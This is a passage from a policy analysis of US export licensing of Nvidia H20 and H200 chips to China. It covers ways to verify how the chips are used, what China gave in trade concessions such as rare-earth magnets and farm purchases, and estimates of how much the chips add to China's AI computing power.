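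CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a chip's failure to respond to a location check may prove little, because some data centres stay off the internet for security and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost a company like Nvidia under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That is small beside Nvidia's revenue, but some of the servers would have to be in China to check H200s in Shanghai with any precision. Beijing would have to allow this, and in 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features.

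A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. As CSIS notes, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Location checks can therefore help verify a security condition, but verifying a safety condition requires other evidence as well.

**Registries and inspections.** A chip registry would omit any chips that were not reported to it. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022, and that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An American registry would also miss chips Huawei has made in China, unless Beijing reported them.

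Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding undeclared sites is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably locate one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Inspections have also met resistance in the past. The Soviet Union refused them for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

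Inspectors could check a data centre's workloads if it kept a log of what its chips did. They would pick some entries and repeat the work on other computers. If the results matched and the log accounted for nearly all the chips' available hours, too few hours would remain for a secret training run. But both governments would have to trust the computers used for the repeat, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. A determined state could also divide a large run among many small sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with about a twenty-seventh of the computation, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

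Scher and Thiergart find limits on communication between chips more promising. Engineers would connect a group of, for example, 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could answer users' questions (inference) but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require access to the site as well as minor changes to existing technology. But the arrangement does not suit Beijing well, because Chinese officials reportedly want Nvidia's chips for training and domestic ones for inference.

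More ambitious checks would use a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate, which would mean they arrive between late 2027 and 2030.

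**Model tests.** A secure area on a chip can confirm which model inspectors are testing without revealing its weights, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that rewording the prompts can change test results considerably, and that the British government's AI institute says such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A seller could confirm that a Chinese developer had carried out the agreed tests, but would learn less about whether the model was dangerous.

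### Conditional exports for neutral states only

In his rebuilding.tech article, Burga proposes conditional exports for neutral countries but rules them out for China and Russia. When he wrote, a US licence exception let a company in many countries import computing power equal to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would cut this limit to 200 in places where he suspected smuggling, but keep the higher limit for chips with approved security features. If someone defeated those features, the United States would be no worse off than before. The exception came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS repealed in November 2026, so the plan would now need a new legal basis.

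Burga excludes China because a motivated state can probably get round any of the mechanisms. In Malaysia or the Emirates, the likely opponent is a smuggler, who must divert the chips without the local authorities or the exporter noticing. In China it could be the government, which controls the network and the police, can enter the data centre, and employs engineers who could take chips apart to extract their keys. A neutral government also has more reason than China does to admit American inspectors, since it has no comparable chip industry and wants more deliveries.

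He assumes that without conditions the chips would stay out of China. This stopped being true for the H200 in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences without safety conditions. Adding an imperfect check to a sale Washington already allows does not make the sale more dangerous, by the same reasoning Burga applies to neutral countries. The danger is that the check will be used to justify selling more or better chips. His objection therefore still applies to selling Blackwell chips to China under conditions, but much less to adding conditions to H200 sales.

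### An illustration: licences in tranches

The United States could reduce the risk of delivering its side of the deal first by releasing the chips in tranches, each after China has met a named obligation. In a hypothetical deal, which uses invented quantities and which no government has proposed, Washington would license 200,000 H200s, and the two governments would agree on the tests in advance.

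| Tranche | H200s released | Obligation to meet first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | Buyers register every chip and its site; Beijing agrees to give notice of any training run on them above 10²⁶ FLOP | Register compared with Nvidia's shipping records |
| 2 | 40,000 | The chips in the first tranche are where the register puts them | Inspectors count a random sample |
| 3 | 60,000 | Developers using the chips test new models for help with biological weapons and share the results before release | Joint tests on a secured copy of the model |
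| 4 | 80,000 | Data centres keep complete logs of large workloads | Inspectors repeat a sample of the logged work |

The promise to give notice has to come before any delivery because, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the first 20,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months. Most proposals for international agreements would set a lower threshold, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP according to Scholefield and colleagues. The same chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week.

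The early tranches are smaller so that Washington can withhold more chips while it learns whether the arrangement works. If inspectors asked to see 1,000 registered chips and found only 900, BIS would hold back the other 180,000 until the buyers explained the gap, and China would keep at most the 20,000 it had received. The January 2026 rule does not require such stages. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent before any had shipped, according to the licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe.

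BIS could write the buyers' duties into export licences, as it already does with its security certifications. Promises by Beijing would require an agreement between the two governments, and American developers would probably have to give the same notice of large training runs. The deal would also have to stay separate from the trade truce. If Washington held back the second tranche of chips because China had bought too few soybeans, Beijing would conclude that the safety obligations were a pretext and have less reason to meet the next one.

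Two weaknesses would remain even if both sides acted in good faith. First, H200s may be too small a reward, since Beijing was already keeping many of them out of the country in 2026. Blackwell chips would be a larger reward, but Burga's objection fully applies to them. Second, once the fourth tranche had arrived, Washington would have nothing left to withhold, and the developers could immediately stop testing their models. Chinese companies would have reason to comply only as long as they expected to need another delivery.

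## What the United States got in return

Washington attached no safety condition to its chip licences, so anything it got in return for the chips was in trade. China made concessions in 2025 and 2026, including on magnets, soybeans and aircraft, but Washington was also cutting tariffs and lifting other export controls, and China may have made its concessions in exchange for any of these.

### What China promised and delivered

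Apart from the rare-earth licences of June 2025, most of China's promises come from three meetings between Trump and Xi. At Busan in October 2025, China promised to buy soybeans and suspended its newest rare-earth controls. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The News International's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in Beijing in May 2026 China approved a first purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, pledged to buy at least $17 billion a year of farm goods other than soybeans until 2028, and agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In Washington that September, China agreed to import American coal, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither the Busan fact sheet nor the Beijing one mentions AI chips.

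| What China gave | Delivery by late November 2026 | Evidence that chips were the price |
|---|---|---|
| Faster licences for rare earths and magnets | Exports recovered, but to below their earlier level | Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks linked the H20 to the talks; Beijing denied a trade |
| Suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls | Extended | None; both governments paired it with the Affiliates Rule |
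| Suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Extended | Weak; the ban answered Biden's chip controls, but China extended the suspension after new ones |
| Soybeans | On target, according to American officials | None |
| $17 billion a year of other farm goods | $7.2 billion from January to September | None; Beijing ties more purchases to tariff cuts |
| 200 Boeing aircraft | One order for 50, which may or may not count | None |
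| At least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due | None |

American officials accept that China has kept its promise to buy soybeans, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. But soybean shipments to China fell by 33 per cent to 14.5 million tonnes in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026). The pledge is for purchases, which can come months before delivery. The fall also implies that shipments were about 21.6 million tonnes a year earlier, so the annual target of 25 million mostly restores trade that the tariff war had interrupted.

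China is further behind on other farm goods. The $7.2 billion it bought in the first nine months of 2026 was the least for that period since 2019, according to a Reuters analysis in HeadTopics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny* (2026). Washington cannot easily call this a breach, because it has never said whether purchases began counting toward the pledge in May or will begin counting when China finishes cutting its farm tariffs. Even if China met the pledge in full, it would not set a record, since it bought more than $20 billion of such goods in 2022, according to Western Ag Network's *China pledges $17 billion in US ag purchases*. In November Beijing made further purchases conditional on the two governments carrying out the tariff reductions they had agreed in September, as Good (2026) reports in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*, and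 did not mention chips.

The aircraft will take longer still. On 24 November Xiamen Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737s for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Analysts at the bank Jefferies took this as the first firm order under the 200-aircraft pledge, but the airline's parent company did not say so in its filing, according to Reuters' *China Southern orders 50 jets in Boeing's biggest China deal* (2026). Boeing and Airbus expect China to need about 9,000 new aircraft by 2045, so Chinese airlines would probably have bought some of these anyway. Beijing also extended its mineral suspension on 24 November, shortly after Trump helped bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia, but The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection.

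### Magnets before and after June 2025

Magnets are the only item that American officials publicly tied to a chip, and Chinese customs publishes monthly data on magnet exports. The figures below, in tonnes a month, come from Profit's *China’s rare earth magnet exports to U.S. jump 660% in June* (2025), UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high*, Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026) and The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026). They exclude magnets inside finished products such as motors.

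| Period | Magnet exports to the United States | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 average | 586 | No magnet controls |
| May 2025 | 46 | Licensing in force since April |
| June 2025 | 353 | London talks, 9–10 June |
| September 2025 | 420.5 | H20 licences granted, hardly any sales |
| October 2025 | 656.3 | China announced wider controls; Busan meeting on the 30th |
| January–June 2026 average | 479 | H200 licences available |
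| August 2026 | 512 | Few H200 shipments by mid-July |

China's exports of rare earth magnets to the United States rose more than sevenfold between May and June 2025. According to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, the May figure was low because Beijing had delayed export licences after the Geneva talks to put pressure on Washington, which returned to negotiations after American factories began to close for lack of supplies. The June recovery came before the H20 promise of 14 July and long before Nvidia could deliver any chips. China may have acted on a private American assurance about the H20, but Washington had also offered concessions on chip-design software, jet engine parts and student visas, and these alone could explain the recovery.

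Magnet supplies also recovered for countries with no AI chips to offer. China's magnet exports to all buyers rose from 1,238 tonnes in May to 6,146 tonnes in August, after deals with the European Union as well as the United States, according to Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). In September the worldwide total was 17.5 per cent higher than a year before, while exports to the United States were about a third below their 2024 monthly average of 621 tonnes. Comparing one month with an annual average is rough, but it provides no evidence that the H20 promise won American buyers better treatment than others.

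The October peak in magnet exports is also hard to credit to diplomacy. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, when nearly all of that month's magnets must already have left China, though UNN attributed the peak to the easing of tensions at the end of the month. American buyers were more likely stocking up after Beijing announced its wider controls on 9 October. In the first half of 2026, with the H200 open to licensing, monthly exports averaged 27 per cent less than in October 2025.

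American officials have complained about China's rare earth deliveries for much of 2026. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave China a "passing grade" in May, but said in October that rare earths were not arriving at the agreed volume or pace, according to Mint's *'Fully and immediately': US urges China to honour trade commitments*. One official told the Financial Times that China had delivered two-thirds of what it promised, which Beijing denies. Realtid's *Trots avtal* reported that respondents to a US-China Business Council survey of 134 American companies described several metals as almost impossible to get.

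Buyers elsewhere are paying more too. China earned 46.4 per cent more from exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, although it shipped 8.7 per cent less, according to ANI's *Chinas rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose about 60 per cent, though a change in the mix of products may explain part of the increase.

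### Three explanations of the reversals

Washington may have traded the chips for rare earths, given in to Nvidia's lobbying, or come to believe that selling was good policy. Each explanation implies different next steps by the two governments.

Lutnick's and Bessent's statements support the view that the H20 was part of an exchange for magnets. In his July interview, Bessent spoke of having "settled on tariffs, on the export controls" before the next stage of talks, according to Export Compliance Daily, which puts the controls among the matters under negotiation. If chips were exchanged for magnets, trade in the two should have risen and fallen together, and Washington should have held chips back when magnets fell short. But China kept exporting magnets in 2025 while its companies bought almost no H20s. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that White House and trade office staff thought China was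 breaking the agreement, but that Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press the issue. There is no public sign that Washington slowed H200 licences in response.

If lobbying explained the decisions, they would follow Huang's access to Trump, whatever China did, and the terms would suit Nvidia. The timing fits in July 2025, when the promise came days after Huang's meeting at the White House. Trump's effort to bring Huang back in November 2026 also shows how much Trump values him. But Nvidia could not prevent the April ban, lost the argument over Blackwell, and has to pay the 25 per cent tariff. Its influence also doesn't explain why Washington lifted its curbs on design software, which other companies sell.

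A government that believed in selling chips would license them without asking for anything in return and urge China to buy. The H200 decision fits this well, because Trump named nothing that China would do in return. The H20 decision fits less well, because Bessent was still citing the ban as proof of toughness in June 2025, so officials would have had to change their minds within five weeks.

Officials may have changed their minds about selling the chips, and Huang may have persuaded them. In the July interview in which he mentioned the magnets, Lutnick also made much the same case for selling as Huang, according to NTD. An official whom Huang had persuaded would be acting on a sincere belief and also responding to lobbying. Bargaining and Huang's visit both seem to have played a part in the H20 decision, but bargaining explains very little of the H200 decision.

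### Lifting a three-month-old ban

Defenders of the H20 decision can argue that the United States regained its supply of magnets without giving up any long-standing protection. Nvidia had sold the chip legally in China until April 2025, and China's magnet licensing dated from the same month, so each government was restoring access it had only recently restricted.

By allowing H20 sales again, the United States gave up nothing compared with March 2025, before the ban, but it lost whatever protection the ban would have provided from July onwards. People who thought the ban was a mistake therefore saw no loss, while Moolenaar, who had asked for it in January, saw a large one. Which of them was right depends on what the H20 can do for Chinese developers, not on how long the ban had been in place.

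Neither country returned to the export rules it had in March 2025. China kept its licensing system, and its magnet exports to the United States have stayed below their earlier average. The United States still required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia sold hardly any under that requirement.

Trading away new restrictions also encourages governments to invent more of them. When the two governments suspended the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls at Busan, neither gained much beyond what it had in August. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, saw a more lasting harm. He wrote after the H20 decision that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls "a negotiable and transactional part of the trade relationship" and had "finally succeeded".

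### Was the H200 decision an exchange at all?

Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, so the argument from novelty does not apply to it. Allowing those sales was a new concession, which Trump made on 8 December 2025, 39 days after the Busan meeting.

The American concessions that the White House listed after Busan were already substantial, and the deal makes sense without a hidden agreement on chips. Trump could still have made Xi a promise about chips there, since the two did talk about Nvidia, and he might have waited to see whether China would start buying soybeans before he kept it.

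Alternatively, Trump could have allowed the H200 exports in exchange for the pledges that China made in Beijing the following May. This seems less likely, because Beijing spent those five months deciding how tightly to limit H200 imports, and governments seldom make concessions to get goods they are trying to keep out.

The decision may still have earned goodwill. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that the Chinese found it "very reassuring" to see Trump support Huang, and Beijing did not retaliate against the remote-access rule. But Xi has his own reasons to avoid a quarrel, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027. Trump did not ask for restraint, and it is unclear how much of China's restraint came from the H200 decision.

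### Which side had more leverage

Both governments were using a kind of pressure that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponised interdependence". In a 2019 article, they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The classic example is the network of bank messages and dollar payments, which the United States has used in both ways.

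AI chips and rare earths are both chokepoints in this sense. Washington controls Nvidia's exports, and China makes more than 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets and 99 per cent of its primary low-purity gallium. Licensing also gives each government some of the panopticon effect, because the government learns who is buying and for what. The chokepoints differ mostly in how quickly they do damage, since a shortage of magnets closes factories within weeks, while a shortage of new chips slows developers over months or years.

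Magnets are also easier to ration than chips. In September 2026 China was hoping to use more rare-earth licences as a bargaining chip, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, which means offering supply it had already promised at Busan. Washington can ration licences too, but threatening to withhold chips has little force while Beijing is stopping hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. The threat works better when it covers computing power that Beijing wants and cannot yet replace. The remote-access rule drew a much sharper response than any delay to the H200.

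Using a chokepoint weakens it, because the targeted buyers look for other suppliers. In the US-China Business Council survey, 29 per cent of companies had already begun switching to sources outside China, and another 47 per cent were looking but had found no workable alternative. Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics notes that a truce has the opposite effect, because access to cheap Chinese material makes ending the dependence feel less urgent. Huang makes the same argument about selling chips to China. China had the stronger short-term position in 2025, and it still does in magnets. The American advantage in advanced chips may last longer, because rivals have to catch up with technology that keeps improving, whereas refining is a known process that other countries can build with enough time and money.

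### The records that would settle it

The most useful document on the H20 would be the agreement that the two governments signed in late June 2025 but never published. If it mentions chips, Lutnick was describing a real exchange. If it covers only design software, engine parts and similar items, the H20 came later, as an extra. The American notes from the London talks would show whether anyone offered "certain chips", as a senior official said on 9 June, and how He Lifeng replied.

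BIS's files would help establish when officials were told to approve H20 licences. An instruction dated before Huang's July meeting with Trump would be evidence against lobbying as the deciding cause, while one dated the day after would be strong evidence for it. The files should also contain any objections from the Defense Department and other agencies that review licences. For the H200, the useful records are the memos from the weeks of discussion before 8 December 2025 and the American notes on what Trump and Xi said about chips at Busan.

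A list of the magnet licences approved by China's Commerce Ministry, by date and customer, would help test the exchange by showing whether American buyers got a burst of them after 14 July 2025, but Beijing is unlikely to release one. Monthly customs totals are too coarse to show whether approvals rose on a particular day. Congress could instead ask American companies when their licences arrived. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has already published records of which Chinese buyers the US Commerce Department approved. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January 2027, could demand the instructions behind those approvals.

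## How much the chips add to China's computing power

The H20 and H200 gave Washington bargaining power only if they would add substantially to the computing power China could get without them. Chinese companies can buy chips made in China, import American chips under licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in foreign data centres. Analysts have estimated the computing power from each source, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. An H200 counts as one because it has the same TPP as an H100, and an H20 counts as about 0.15.

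### Chips made in China

McGuire's estimate that China would produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026 is in line with other forecasts. Khan and colleagues expected 1 to 2 per cent. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Huawei's output for the year at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of its confidence interval.

Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and place beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies had produced little of it by the start of 2026. Epoch AI therefore estimated how many of Huawei's Ascend chips each source of HBM could equip.

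| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory used instead of HBM, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

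Much higher estimates of Chinese production usually count processors without memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. Huawei could not use most of them without more memory, so this doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate. But Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese memory makers expand faster than expected.

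Disagreements about how many chips Huawei makes matter less than they seem to, because Huawei is far behind Nvidia even on high estimates. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made two forecasts, one assuming that Huawei produced 400,000 chips in 2025 and the other 800,000, twice the highest public estimate he knew of. Huawei's computing power came to under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in the lower forecast and about 5 per cent in the higher one, and fell to 1 or 2 per cent by 2027. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, so the higher assumption was probably about right.

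Comparing processing power also overstates what both companies' chips can do. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100. Nvidia's total counts its newest chips at their 4-bit speed, which exaggerates their advantage in training.

### Imports and smuggling

Licensed imports used to be China's main supply of AI chips. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s, reached China legally, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascends, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By the April 2025 ban, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s.

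Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, they would have made up 6 per cent of the capacity China acquired that year for running AI models, or 10 per cent of the capacity it acquired for training them. At the top of the range, the shares would have been 30 and 40 per cent.

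Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025, using two methods. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from cases involving the server maker Supermicro and the data-centre company Megaspeed. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It also had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public, and chose a median of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each handled, and gave about 700,000.

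Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The two approaches draw on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling could explain the gap, although trading partners' records often differ for innocent reasons.

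Licensed sales may also replace some smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the H20 ban, between April and July 2025. Lifting the ban seems to have reduced black-market demand at first. If the buyer of a licensed chip would otherwise have bought a smuggled one, the sale adds less to China's total computing power than the chip's specifications suggest.

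### Chips rented abroad

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, of which the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million. After allowing for what American AI developers rent, it estimates a range of 670,000 to 9 million for Chinese customers. The upper figure is the most they could be using, and nobody has shown that they use close to that much. Even the lower figure matches Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

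The Institute for Progress forecast that foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, The Straits Times reported. BIS has since required licences for large rentals, so the share from foreign data centres may turn out smaller.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Period | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
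| Huawei's output | 880,000 | 2026 | How much HBM Huawei can get |
| Licensed H20 imports | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | How well TPP measures the H20 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Until the end of 2025 | How much smuggling goes undetected |
| Rental from American cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million | 2026 | Who the customers are |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of the computing power available to China. One analyst counted shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much Chinese developers and their customers would need and got 2.8 million. They compared figures only after finishing, but both relied on a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

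China therefore has a much larger share of the world's computing power than it produces. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American total at between 9 and 12 times China's. Epoch AI's customs data imply a ratio of about seven to one, since 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. For example, the Chinese total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips. On any of these counts, China got most of its computing power from abroad, since it makes only 2 to 4 per cent as much as the United States.

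### The H200s in Hong Kong, counted in H20s

Beijing has held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, CNA reported. Their computing power can be expressed in H20s, the chips over which the bargaining began.

| Measure | H200 | H20 | H20s equal to one H200 | H20s equal to 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 | 6.7 | 4.0 million |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 720,000 |

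The figure of 4 million is the better guide for training a large model. Memory bandwidth matters more for running one, and the best estimate lies somewhere between the two figures.

To produce one token for one user with a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, a chip has to read 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. An H20 can do the arithmetic about 2,100 times a second but can read the parameters only 57 times. An H200 can do the arithmetic 14,000 times a second and read the parameters 69 times. Because reading is the slower step on both chips, the user would get only about 20% more tokens a second from the H200, although it has almost seven times the processing power.

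Commercial services answer many users at once, so the chip can read the model's parameters from memory once for all of them and use more of its processing power. Processing a user's question before answering it also depends more on processing power than on memory bandwidth. Both factors favour the H200, but each additional conversation also uses bandwidth, so the advantage is usually well below 6.7 times.

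How much Washington gave up depends on how the chips are measured. Before the ban, China bought H20s with the processing power of 220,000 H100s, or about 1.5 million H20s. The H200s in Hong Kong have 2.7 times the TPP of all those H20s but only half their memory bandwidth. An official who valued the H20 by its TPP in 2025 would have asked for too little in return, particularly as Chinese companies wanted it for running models.

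The number of H200s that enter China matters more than the quality of each one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this point when Trump approved the chip, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without limits. The table adds different numbers of H200s to Huawei's estimated 2026 output and compares each total with Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

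| H200s entering China in 2026 | Added to Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 26 |
| 200,000, the most Beijing was reportedly likely to approve | 1.08 million | 21 |
| 600,000, the stock reported in Hong Kong | 1.48 million | 16 |
| 2 million, the estimated demand without limits | 2.88 million | 8 |

These multiples are rough. They leave out smuggling, rental and other companies' chips, and not all of Nvidia's output goes to American customers. Khan and colleagues modelled the same question in more detail and found a larger effect. They estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, and between about 1.3 and 6.7 times as much if Washington allowed unlimited H200 sales. The 1.3 figure assumes very high Chinese demand and American customers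 who do not use 4-bit arithmetic. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any one year before 2028 or 2029.

### Are chips still the bottleneck?

These comparisons assume that computing power will keep limiting what developers can do. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy think tank Chatham House, rejects the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smuggling has undermined the controls and that developers now improve their models through better algorithms and designs as well as more chips. It also argues that countries gain from AI by using it widely, often with smaller models that don't need the best hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at far lower cost than American companies despite the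 controls. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's memory management and use of synthetic data.

Smugglers get chips into China despite the export controls. Chinese companies want the chips so much that dealers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

The argument about efficiency is stronger, but better methods also help whoever has more chips. Suppose a new technique cuts the computation needed for a given model by two-thirds. A developer with 10,000 chips can then do what used to take 30,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take 300,000. The larger developer can still do ten times as much, as long as both know the technique. American companies can copy much of what DeepSeek does because it publishes its models and papers, while they keep many of their own methods secret.

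Finding new techniques takes computing power too. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. More chips also lead to better products and more revenue, which pays for more research.

DeepSeek is a poor example of a company that can do without American chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan think it probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before Washington tightened the controls in 2023. DeepSeek itself has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper that McGuire cites. Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper, also reported that companies still preferred chips like the H100 and H200 for heavy training work, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*.

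Wide use of AI also requires chips, because every answer a model gives takes computing power. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage is one possible cause, but lower prices and a different market could also explain much of the gap.

Chatham House has a stronger case on dangers that do not depend on who is ahead. A model of a certain ability might help someone make a biological weapon, and each gain in efficiency lets developers reach that ability with fewer chips. A tenfold American lead in computing power can delay Chinese developers in reaching it but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

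### The gap between the models

McGuire thinks China trails the United States in AI by eight months, but he did not say how he measured the gap. Such estimates change with every major release, and they usually compare public models, so they leave out unreleased ones.

An eight-month lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. McGuire's earlier paper says that the computation used to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a leading developer would train with about 2.6 times as much computation as a Chinese developer eight months behind. The tenfold shortage that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate for China as a whole would correspond to a lag of about 19 months.

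Chinese developers have several ways to do better than the national totals imply. They can concentrate their chips on training, rent Blackwells abroad, or find more efficient methods, as Chatham House stresses. McGuire also accuses them of "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Some of these methods depend on American chips or models, so the small gap is not good evidence that chips no longer matter. McGuire's forecast of a much wider gap under tighter controls implies that Chinese developers would lose most of these advantages.

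Chinese companies are further behind in the size of their data centres than in total computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A developer that wants to use Chinese chips to match the biggest American training runs will find data centre size a more immediate obstacle than the national total.

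### What need does to the bargain

Washington could ask for more in return for its chips if China needs them more, but selling them would also be more dangerous. If chips matter less and less, as Chatham House argues, the United States loses little by selling them but can expect little in return. Beijing might make a large concession if McGuire is right, but the United States would be giving up its main advantage in AI.

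An exchange could still benefit both countries if China gained more from the chips than the United States lost by giving them up. Small quantities come closest to meeting this condition. An extra 200,000 H200s would add nearly a quarter to Huawei's contribution for 2026, and Nvidia's output would still be 21 times the combined total. But this assumes the chips are spread among many users. McGuire put Colossus, the largest operating data centre when he wrote in December 2025, at about 275,000 H200s, so one Chinese developer with 200,000 could build a training cluster almost three-quarters that size. A cap on the national total, like the one Moolenaar proposed, would not prevent this.

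The chips also lose value over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal 2.6 per cent of Nvidia's output for 2026, but at that rate they would equal only about 1 per cent of its output for 2027. By then Beijing would offer less for them and selling them would do less harm, so Washington would get the most in return while the chips were still dangerous to sell.

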